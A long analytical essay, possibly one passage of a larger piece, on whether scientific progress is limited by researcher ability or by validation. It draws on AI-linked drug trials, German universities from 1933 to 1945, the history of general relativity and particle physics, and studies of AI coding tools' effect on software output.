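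The AI-linked drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the biotech company Nimbus discovered and the Japanese company Takeda is developing. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA expects to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027. The drug is impressive, but it is weak evidence that AI has solved the hard part of drug development. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research resists the label "first AI-approved drug". Other researchers had already shown that the target protein mattered in the disease. Psoriasis treatments are also unusually easy to validate, because a doctor can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

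The drug's timetable shows how little time faster invention alone can save. IntuitionLabs dates the modelling work to around 2016, and Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. If approval comes in 2027, testing and review will have taken about seven of the eleven years, and patients would have waited those seven years even if AI had produced the molecule in an afternoon.

Making drugs cheaper to invent may even lengthen the queue for clinical trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the industry to seven lanes of traffic in front of a single slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. He reports that the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI, expects a "drug abundance" to worsen the industry's productivity problem in the near term. Some of the delay is organisational. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh, told Primack and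 Rychlewski that much of the expense comes from negotiating with hundreds or thousands of trial sites and enrolling patients there. He fears that AI will end up helping with the paperwork but not with the negotiation or enrolment.

AI could do more if it raised predictive validity. Several companies now run virtual trials, which use AI to forecast how a drug will perform in people before anyone pays for the real trial. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a failure that such a forecast might have caught. Novartis had expected annual sales of up to $5 billion from a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, but it missed its goal in a late-stage trial. But these forecasts are also proxies, and people can trust them only after comparing them with the results of real trials across many drugs. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with data from poor models "simply increases the number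 of wrong answers you can generate per second", but he is enthusiastic about firms that start with human data and biologically realistic tests and then use AI to scale them up.

The most informative test under way is the clinical testing of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease. Generative AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein that, according to a lead investigator, nobody had linked to this kind of scarring before. If the drug works, AI will have contributed a better idea about the disease as well as a better molecule. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Phase 3 began in September 2026 with a plan to treat about 320 patients for a year, and the main results are due around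 October 2029.

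## German universities, 1933 to 1945: losing scientists compared with losing laboratories

In drug development, the supply of candidate drugs grew while trials in patients stayed slow. Fields that suddenly lost an input are harder to find, since nobody would expel good scientists or destroy laboratories as an experiment. German universities lost both. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from 1933, and Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Waldinger (2016) used these two episodes to compare what people and facilities contribute to research.

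### Why the two losses count as natural experiments

Comparing well-staffed departments with poorly staffed ones reveals little, because good scientists prefer good departments and both attract money for equipment. A natural experiment avoids this problem if something unrelated to research changes the staff or the equipment.

The dismissals began with a law of April 1933 that removed civil servants who had even one Jewish grandparent or held political views the regime opposed. Most professors were civil servants, so a department's losses depended on its members' ancestry and opinions, not on how well its research was going. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012), a longer working-paper version of the study, puts the losses by 1940 at 15 percent of physicists, 14 percent of chemists and 19 percent of mathematicians. The losses were very uneven. Heidelberg, for example, lost three of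 its five mathematicians, two of its 19 chemists and none of its physicists.

Bomb damage was mostly luck. Allied directives never listed universities as targets, and the bombers could not have picked out a physics building. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Göttingen's mathematics department lost ten of its 16 members but suffered no bomb damage. The mathematics department at Dresden's technical university kept all eight of its members but lost its entire premises.

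Waldinger followed 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 German and Austrian universities, at seven points between 1926 and 1980. He measured each department's output by adding up its scientists' papers in leading journals over five years. A second measure gave more weight to frequently cited papers. He expressed output in standard deviations within each subject so that he could compare, for example, a chemistry department with a mathematics department. If output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the middle of its subject to about the 42nd percentile.

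In simplified form, his main equation is

output = department effect + year effect + β<sub>t</sub> × scientists dismissed + γ<sub>t</sub> × share of facilities destroyed

The department effect accounts for some departments always having been better, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all of them. The coefficients β and γ have a separate value for each year t, which shows how long the effects of each loss lasted.

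### How far output fell

| Loss | Fall in output (standard deviations) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of scientists (about one person) | 0.2 | None by 1980 |
| 10 percent of facilities | 0.05 | By 1961 |
| 10 percent of facilities, corrected for errors in the damage records | 0.13 | By 1970 |
| One scientist from the top 5 percent | 0.7 to 1.6 | None by 1980 |

By 1970 the bombed departments were slightly ahead of the others, perhaps because they had been rebuilt with newer facilities, though the evidence for this is weak. Waldinger estimates that over the whole period the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by about 9,600 papers in leading journals, or a third, while bombing reduced output by about 1,000 papers, or 6 percent.

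The four-to-one ratio between the short-run effects is uncertain. If the two effects had been equal in 1950, chance would have produced a gap that large about one time in ten. Errors in the damage records also make bombing look less harmful than it was. When Waldinger corrected for them with a separate set of records, the effect of losing 10 percent of facilities rose to more than half the effect of losing 10 percent of scientists, and it was still 0.11 in 1961. The difference in how long the losses lasted is more solid. By 1970, the bombed departments had recovered on every measure he tried, but the departments with dismissals had not.

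### Buildings are not the same as validation

Waldinger measured the destruction of buildings, which may have held unique instruments or just desks. His findings therefore don't establish that researcher ability, rather than validation, limited German science.

Comparing the three subjects gives a rough test of how bombing harmed research. If it did so mainly by stopping experiments, it should have hurt chemistry much more than mathematics, because chemists need laboratories, while mathematicians can check a proof with paper, a library and a few colleagues. Waldinger found no difference between the subjects. His estimates for single subjects are imprecise, so he could have missed a real difference, but the result doesn't support treating bomb damage as a measure of lost validation.

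Facilities were also easier to replace. A university could move chemists from a bombed building into the physics building, but its physicists couldn't do the work of the chemists it had dismissed. When Waldinger used the average damage to all of a university's science departments, which allows for such moves, the short-run effect doubled to 0.11. After the war, the universities rebuilt their bombed facilities, and some required up to 1,000 hours of building work from each student. Most had finished by the end of the 1950s. Because Germany could replace the facilities, the quick recovery doesn't show that its scientists could have done without them.

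A study of modern laboratory accidents provides more useful evidence on instruments. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected about a hundred fires, malfunctions, crimes and natural disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. They matched 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists then published 16 percent fewer papers on average and showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories were not damaged carried on as before.

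Scientists recovered within about two years if they lost only equipment and materials that a supplier could replace. The lasting decline came from losing things that scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, animal strains and specimen collections. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Laboratories often rely on such things for validation, because they make it possible to run tests that nobody else can.

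This finding is consistent with the German recovery if most of what the bombs destroyed was generic. It also makes equipment harder to separate from people, since instruments that scientists build themselves take years of their time and judgement. Baruffaldi and Gaessler did not study the loss of scientists, so their results cannot show whether losing scientists or losing laboratories does more harm. The results do rule out the general conclusion that laboratories matter little. Waldinger (2012) himself warns in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* that science now depends far more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, than it did in the 1930s.

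### Why the loss of scientists lasted

The government had expelled many of Germany's best scientists, including 11 past or future Nobel laureates. The dismissed physicists made up 15 percent of their profession, but their papers accounted for 64 percent of all citations to its work from 1928 to 1932. The dismissed mathematicians made up 19 percent of their field and had 61 percent of its citations, while the dismissed chemists made up 14 percent of theirs and had 23 percent. The damage, measured by citations, was largest and most persistent in mathematics, followed by physics and then chemistry, although most of the estimates for physics could be due to chance.

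We can't tell from the ranking of the subjects why they differed. Mathematics might depend most on people because checking proofs takes few resources, but mathematics and physics had also lost better scientists than chemistry had.

Departments stayed smaller for decades after the dismissals. By 1980 they had regained their size, but their output was still low. The quality of their hires had fallen. Each dismissal lowered the quality of hires by about 0.05 standard deviations, an effect still detectable in 1980, and the dismissal of a star researcher lowered it much more. Stars had helped Göttingen recruit before 1933. The mathematician David Hilbert helped to attract the physicist Max Born, who used his influence to bring in the experimentalist James Franck. Göttingen lost Born and Franck, who both won Nobel Prizes, in 1933. Departments with dismissals also trained weaker doctoral students,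 and German universities often hired their own graduates.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), a separate study of the same dismissals, found no sign that stars make the colleagues around them more productive. It followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed in departments with many dismissals did no worse than those in departments with none, even when the colleagues they lost were exceptionally good.

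Losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, according to estimates in a draft of that study, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009). The loss appeared only where the two had written together in the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities, so collaborating with a scientist in another city seems to have helped output more than working in the same department as a star.

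If star scientists raise a department's output largely by attracting other good scientists, the department's loss overstates the field's. A gifted young physicist who avoided Göttingen after 1933 might have gone to Munich and done equally good work there. Waldinger's method would then count both Göttingen's loss and Munich's gain, widening the gap between them even though German physics as a whole had lost nothing. Most of the expelled scientists found posts at foreign universities, so physics worldwide lost less than German physics did. The departmental estimate is the right one for a dean deciding whom to hire, but it is too high by an unknown amount for someone asking what limits a whole field.

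### Ukraine since 2022

The war in Ukraine has again removed scientists and damaged laboratories at the same time. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that the country's scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers in 2022 than in 2021, and that the number they wrote with Russian scientists fell by more than 40 percent. It also found that 22 of the country's top 100 universities had suffered physical destruction.

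They attribute most of the decline to the loss of scientists and of international cooperation, and only a little to damaged facilities. This matches the German pattern, but the evidence is much weaker. Papers appear long after the experiments, so most of those published in 2022 probably reported work finished before missiles could have damaged the laboratories. The effects of damaged equipment may take years to appear in published research.

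It is also unclear how many scientists Ukraine has lost. Among 535 leading researchers, 5.4 percent had published from a foreign address. The science ministry estimated that 10 percent of all researchers had left, and a survey in early 2023 put the figure at 18.9 percent. Some who stayed joined the army or worked through power cuts, and both reduce research even when ability is unchanged and no laboratory has been directly hit. So far, the evidence from Ukraine gives a little support to the German short-run result and none to the more important finding about recovery.

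### What happens when a star dies

Sudden deaths avoid some of these difficulties, because a scientist who dies can't keep working elsewhere. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. They identified 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They compared these scientists' co-authors at medical schools with similar co-authors of elite scientists who had survived.

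After a star scientist died, co-authors' output, adjusted for the quality of the papers, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Each star had 47 co-authors on average. If these were all about equally productive, their combined loss equals the entire output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own future work.

The stars had an average of $11 million in federal grants, so they might have helped their co-authors through money and contacts alone. But Azoulay and colleagues found that the decline was no steeper for co-authors of stars who had strong links to the main US funder of medical research, or who were central in the network of collaborators. Former trainees, who might have relied most on a patron, fared no worse than other co-authors. The decline was steeper among co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and among those whose star was more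 highly cited. This is good evidence that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, although it doesn't distinguish stars who invent new ideas from stars who know which available ideas are worth testing.

However, the rest of the field may gain. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early. Papers by the stars' collaborators fell steeply, as before, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and often came from scientists who were new to the subfield.

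A star scientist can give collaborators valuable ideas and still keep outsiders away, perhaps without intending to. Anyone who looked only at the collaborators would overestimate how much the field depended on the star.

### When able people arrive

All these studies measure how much output falls when a field loses an input, but an input is the binding constraint only if adding more of it would raise output. In the toy field with 20 ideas and 20 tests, losing half of either halves the output, yet doubling only one of them adds nothing.

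Many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1992, following the collapse of the Soviet Union. This allowed a more relevant test, of what happens when a field gains able researchers rather than loses them. Soviet mathematicians had concentrated on different topics from the Americans, so some American specialities received many able newcomers and others few. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compares American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet research to those whose work did not.

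After the newcomers arrived, Americans in the overlapping specialities published less and became less likely to produce outstanding papers. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased total output. If American mathematics had mainly lacked able people, one would expect the newcomers to have added to its output and perhaps inspired their American colleagues.

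This result doesn't show that mathematics was short of validation, since a proof needs no laboratory. More likely, universities had limited posts and journals had limited pages, so the newcomers partly displaced people already there. Publication counts can also be a misleading measure of progress. A journal with room for 50 papers a year publishes 50 whether its contributors are good or brilliant, so mathematics could improve without changing the count.

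### How much weight the star sign can bear

In a field short of tests, losing some ideas should make little difference. If the toy field has 200 ideas and 20 tests, removing a tenth of the ideas does not reduce its output. High returns to star researchers are therefore a sign that ability is the limit, and on this reasoning the German dismissals look like strong evidence that it was.

But the physicists who were dismissed had often designed the apparatus, run the experiments, judged other people's results and chosen what to try next, as well as supplying ideas. In terms of the toy field, the dismissals simultaneously reduced the number of ideas, the number of tests and the share of tested ideas that were right. The sign is more informative where different people do these jobs. In drug development, for example, a chemist can leave a company without affecting its ability to run trials.

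Stars also tend to have the best equipment, the largest grants and a reputation that attracts students. Azoulay and his co-authors could rule out some of these advantages as explanations because they had thousands of collaborators to compare, but a handful of famous names is too few for that. We can instead look at stars who moved without their equipment. If they soon produced outstanding work in an ordinary laboratory, their ability probably explains more of their success than their instruments do. If they produced little until they had rebuilt their apparatus, the instruments mattered too.

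Papers and citations measure what other scientists value, which is a proxy for whether an idea is right. The two should match closely in a field with fast and reliable validation. Where reliable validation takes decades, a star may be someone whose ideas colleagues admire but nobody has yet tested, and losing that person would still reduce the number of highly cited papers. A fall in highly cited papers after scientists leave is therefore least reliable as a sign that a field is limited by researcher ability when the field's validation is weakest. This is a reason for caution about the claim that alignment depends on a few rare people.

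## Theoretical physics: what able researchers achieve when experiments are out of reach

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is the best-known case of a scientist reaching a correct theory with almost no new experiments. People often cite it when they argue for making alignment researchers more intelligent. Particle theorists have hoped for a similar success since they completed the Standard Model in the 1970s. That theory covers all the known particles and every force except gravity. The field still attracts some of the most able people in science, but nobody has found the Standard Model's successor.

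### The evidence Einstein had

Einstein had three main pieces of evidence. Experiments supported his 1905 special theory of relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly over any distance. Experimenters had also confirmed very precisely that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. Finally, Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain, a discrepancy that takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

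In Newton's theory, it is a coincidence that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) describes how Einstein turned this coincidence into a principle in 1907. According to the principle, a person in a small sealed box can't tell whether the box is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. Light crossing an accelerating box follows a curved path relative to the box, so gravity must bend light too. In 1911 Einstein realised that astronomers could look for this bending in starlight that passes close to the Sun.

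Turning the principle into equations took four more years. Einstein wanted equations that held for observers in any state of motion, conserved energy and momentum, and gave Newton's results where gravity is weak. Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics. *Genesis of general relativity* (2012) reports that, according to Einstein's notebook, he had considered a candidate resembling the final equations by the end of 1912. He gave it up because he couldn't reconcile the three requirements. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory, the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"), which gave up the requirement that the equations hold for observers in any state of motion.

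Mercury's orbit could have shown Einstein that the *Entwurf* theory was wrong. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) recounts that he and another friend, Michele Besso, solved the theory's equations for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. They got about 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43, but Einstein kept the theory for two more years. When he replaced it with new equations in November 1915, he had the correct figure within days. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) attributes this speed to the notes from his work with Besso, since he already knew how to do the calculation.

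So Einstein did have validation. Astronomers had spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit, and he could check each set of equations against their measurements at his desk. The final equations also contained no constant he could adjust to produce the 43 arcseconds per century, so a wrong theory would very probably have given a different number.

### What the 1919 eclipse added

Other able physicists drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström built a theory of gravity that respected special relativity and in which gravity doesn't bend light. Einstein also changed his prediction. His final theory gave a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, twice what he had calculated in 1911.

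In May 1919 two British expeditions photographed the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse, one from the island of Príncipe and the other from Sobral in Brazil. They set out to test whether the Sun deflected starlight by the amount Einstein predicted, by half that amount, or not at all (*100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*, 2019). Arthur Eddington's plates from Príncipe gave a deflection of 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds (*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, 2014). A modern reanalysis of the best Sobral plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 (cited in *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity*, 2019), which is 1.4 margins of error from Einstein's prediction and more than nine from half of it.

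The British team discarded plates from a second telescope at Sobral, which had gone out of focus. Those plates pointed towards the half value, so critics have accused Eddington of favouring Einstein. But the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, made the decision, and he didn't share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. The measurements were rough by modern standards but good enough to distinguish between predictions that far apart.

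### Three quiet decades and a revival

After 1919 there was little else in general relativity to test. Historians call the period from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s the theory's low-water mark. Most physicists then saw it as sterile and formal, according to *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (2017). Research continued on cosmology, unified theories and quantum gravity, but *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (Schlattmann and Vogl, 2026) describes scattered groups that had little to do with one another.

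In 1957 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke complained that the experimental support for general relativity was not much better than in 1920. Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967*, quotes him calling this support "really very flimsy evidence on which to hang a theory". Many influential physicists thought the theory too logical to need much testing. Dicke suspected that a better one existed, partly because of philosophical arguments about the origin of inertia. His colleague John Wheeler accepted the theory as Einstein had written it. Both men were very able, worked in the same department and knew the same evidence. Only new measurements could show which of them was right.

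Those measurements soon became possible. In 1958 Rudolf Mössbauer reported an effect that let physicists compare gamma-ray frequencies extremely precisely. By 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka had used it to detect gravity's effect on the frequency of light inside a laboratory. Astronomers then discovered quasars (very bright, distant sources) in 1963, the cosmic background radiation from the early universe in 1964, and pulsars (spinning neutron stars) in 1967. Physicists needed general relativity to make sense of all three. *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* (2017) quotes the astronomer Thomas Gold teasing relativists at a conference in Dallas for being "suddenly experts in a field they hardly knew existed".

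New instruments were only part of the reason for the revival. Schlattmann and Vogl cite a co-authorship study that found the scattered groups had joined into one large network by 1959–60, before the discovery of quasars. Conferences, military funding and young researchers who moved between centres all helped.

Goenner (2016), in *A Golden Age of General Relativity?*, doubts that general relativity needed much reviving. He finds about 12 papers a year from 1925 to 1955 and about 15 a year over the next decade, and he lists important theoretical results from throughout the period. But he notes that physics as a whole doubled its output roughly every 15 years, so a field with flat output would have fallen to about a quarter of its former share in 30 years. Some of the results on his list also had to wait for instruments. For example, theorists had predicted the cosmic background radiation by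 1948, 16 years before anyone observed it. The quiet decades therefore seem to reflect a shortage of tests more than a shortage of ideas, although money and people were also scarce.

### Five hundred papers about a fluctuation

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes protons together, found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle of the Standard Model, in 2012. Theorists hoped they would also find something the model doesn't contain. On 15 December 2015 the collider's two main experiments, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 GeV, as if a new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs were decaying into them.

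*After the hangover* (2016), a post on the particle theorist's blog Resonaances, puts the odds of chance producing such a large excess at that energy in the combined data at about 1 in 100,000. But the experiments look in thousands of places, so some unlikely excesses are bound to appear. After allowing for the other energies it had searched, ATLAS rated its excess at only about two standard deviations, which chance alone produces a few percent of the time.

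Theorists posted more than 95 papers on the excess within two weeks (Physics Today, *Hints of new particle found at CERN leads to deluge of papers*, 2015) and about 175 by early February (Schmidt-Hoberg, *Particle physics going 'gaga'*, 2016). Strumia cited 369 in *Interpreting the 750 GeV digamma excess* (2016), and the total reached some 500 by August (Commissariat, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*, 2016). On 5 August both experiments announced that the excess had disappeared. They had by then collected nearly four times as much data as in 2015, enough for a real particle to show up at more than four standard deviations (Physics Today, *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data*, 2016).

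Particle physicists call such a rush "ambulance chasing", and one of them modelled it while it was going on. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, assumes that the number of new papers each day varies randomly around an average, which falls as interest fades and unexplored ideas run out. If the average falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement, the expected total after T days is

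a × H(bT)

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The constant a sets the scale, and b adjusts the shape of the curve in the early weeks. For the 750 GeV excess, Backović's fit gave a = 77.9 and b = 0.104 per day. H grows like a logarithm, so after the first weeks each doubling of the elapsed time adds about 54 papers.

The formula fits all nine episodes that Backović tried, including the mistaken 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light. This is weak evidence, because an exponential curve fits the episodes about as well, and most bursts of activity start fast and tail off. His forecast was a harder test. From the first 50 days of data, he predicted 271 ± 33 papers by 1 June 2016 and 304 ± 34 by 1 September. Strumia's list alone has 65 more papers than the September forecast. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. The forecast also assumed no major announcements,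 but in March both experiments presented updated analyses that slightly strengthened the signal and may have renewed interest.

Resonaances defends the theorists because they had been looking for a clue for 30 years. They also had a selfish reason to hurry, since papers posted first tend to collect more citations. One that appeared on the day of the announcement had 68 within two weeks. The same blog post calls it "trivial" to write down a model that fitted the data, so the episode is better evidence of plentiful research labour than of plentiful ability. After 500 papers, another one, however brilliant, could not have settled whether the particle existed. Data from more collisions settled the question in less than eight months, because the collider was already running.

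### Waiting for a new instrument

When the instrument doesn't exist yet, theorists can wait for most of a career or longer.

| Prediction | Proposed | First directly observed | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bending by 1.75 arcseconds | 1915 | 1919 | 4 |
| Cosmic background radiation | 1948 | 1964 | 16 |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 |

Scientists began thinking about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in the early 1980s, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, approved its construction in 1994 and circulated the first beam in 2008. CERN puts the construction cost at about 6.5 billion Swiss francs. The preferred successor is a 91-kilometre ring that would cost 15.3 billion francs, or about $19 billion. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports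 that CERN has until 2028 to find the money and that the machine could begin collecting data around 2045. The LHC closed for an upgrade in 2026 and should reopen in 2030.

Politics caused some of the delay. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a partly built collider designed for about three times the LHC's energy. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, thinks that collider would probably have found the Higgs years earlier. More money would shorten the wait, but a new collider would still take more than a decade to build.

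The history of gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts, shows how a field can respond once it has the instrument it needs. At a 1959 conference, Joseph Weber presented an analysis of how to build a detector. Peebles notes that it was the only experimental paper among the 46 in the proceedings. Weber announced detections a decade later, but other groups couldn't reproduce them. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, recorded the first accepted signal in 2015. In 2017 LIGO and its European counterpart Virgo detected waves from two colliding neutron stars, and gamma rays from the same collision arrived 1.7 seconds later, after a journey of about 130 million years. Gravitational waves and light must therefore travel at almost exactly the same speed. Theorists had spent years developing rival theories of gravity in which the speeds differ, and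 this observation ruled out many of them. We would expect such a quick response in a field limited by validation.

### Mathematical consistency as evidence

String theory, the best-known attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings. No planned instrument can test it directly, because its most distinctive effects should appear at energies roughly a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. Very able physicists have disagreed about the theory for four decades, and none of them can produce a measurement that would change the others' minds.

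String theorists reply that mathematical consistency is itself a form of validation. Most attempts to combine gravity with quantum mechanics break down, for example by giving infinite answers. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that string theory avoids one kind of breakdown, but only for very few choices of its underlying symmetry. In 1996 string theorists counted the possible internal states of certain black holes and got exactly the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived by a different method in the 1970s, although nobody had designed string theory to give that answer.

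The philosopher Richard Dawid has developed this reply most fully, including in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) sets out his three arguments, at least two of which must hold together to provide significant support:

- Scientists have looked for alternatives to the theory and found none.
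- The theory explains things that nobody built it to explain.
- Earlier theories with this kind of support went on to pass experimental tests.

The third argument is that consistency and explanatory power have predictive validity as proxies for experiment, which is the decisive test. The Higgs boson is a good example, but physicists have tested few comparable theories, and it's easy to remember the successes. The black hole result has a similar weakness, because nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. Two untested calculations agree, but both could be wrong, as proxies in drug development can be.

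The first argument depends on how thoroughly physicists have searched for alternatives, and the right theory may be one that nobody has thought of. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that careful physicists usually claim only that a theory is the best of those available, and favours developing more rivals. Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who works on one such rival, accepts in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that Dawid's arguments help scientists decide what to work on, but calls them "too weak to grant reliability". He also argues that the LHC's failure to find the extra particles many string theorists expected should sharply lower confidence in string theory.

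String theory's flexibility makes even experimental evidence hard to use. *The 750 GeV LHC diphoton excess from a baryon number conserving* (2016) derives the supposed new particle from a string model and cites about a dozen other string-based attempts. The particle turned out not to exist, but this did not count against string theory. Checking for consistency is useful for eliminating theories that contradict themselves, but it can't identify which of the remaining theories describes nature.

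### Ability with and without clues

General relativity is the best example for Dawid's view. Many physicists trusted it on largely non-empirical grounds in the 1950s, and it has since passed demanding tests on scales from the laboratory to the observable universe. Peebles counts this as a striking success for such reasoning, with the cosmological constant as the one exception. This term in Einstein's equations can make the universe's expansion speed up. Einstein rejected it in 1945 for the sake of "logical economy", and most influential theorists shared his distaste for it, but they later had to restore it because of observations.

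Einstein's later career comes closest to showing what an able physicist can do without good clues. From the mid-1920s until his death in 1955, he searched unsuccessfully for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism. He was older by then and paid little attention to quantum physics, which may partly explain the failure. But he also had no equivalent of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, a precise discrepancy with the old theory that he could test a new one against. Particle theorists today can point to dark matter and the near absence of antimatter, neither of which the Standard Model explains, but so many different models can accommodate these facts that they rule out few ideas.

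In 1915, Einstein's ability replaced most of the usual experiments. He still needed a few clues strong enough to expose wrong theories, and he spent almost three years on a wrong theory even so. In 1914 a sensible physicist could have preferred Nordström's theory to Einstein's, and we know Einstein was right only because astronomers later measured the bending of light. String theorists may have reasoned just as well, but nobody will know until someone finds a way to test their theory.

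## Software and AI research since 2025: what speeds up when research labour becomes cheap

After the 750 GeV excess appeared, theorists wrote hundreds of papers that nobody could check until more data arrived. Software and AI research may now face a lasting version of that problem. Since 2025, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have made research labour very cheap, and they are also highly capable at some tasks. Fields that were short of labour or ability will therefore probably speed up, whereas in fields that were short of validation, work will probably pile up unchecked or be checked less carefully.

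Software developers adopted agents early and keep a record of nearly every change they make, so their work offers the most detailed evidence. Agents produce more work that needs validation, but they also help validate it by reviewing code, writing tests and running experiments, so the evidence isn't a clean test.

### From lines of code to software people use

Developers group related code changes into a commit. They submit one or more commits as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Every so often they package the project as a numbered release for users.

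In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-adopters would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

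| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But people didn't download or rate new apps more in the first three months after launch on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

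Their model treats each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and the new effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

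[θ × A<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and θ is the percentage gain in the next stage's output from 1 percent more of the previous stage's output. Demirer and colleagues find that a σ of 0.25 fits their data. If θ is one half, which is an illustrative value, doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

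### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other trends at the company by comparison with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

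The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46 percent increase to AI. Two other methods give increases of only 14 to 18 percent, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience with the tools. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

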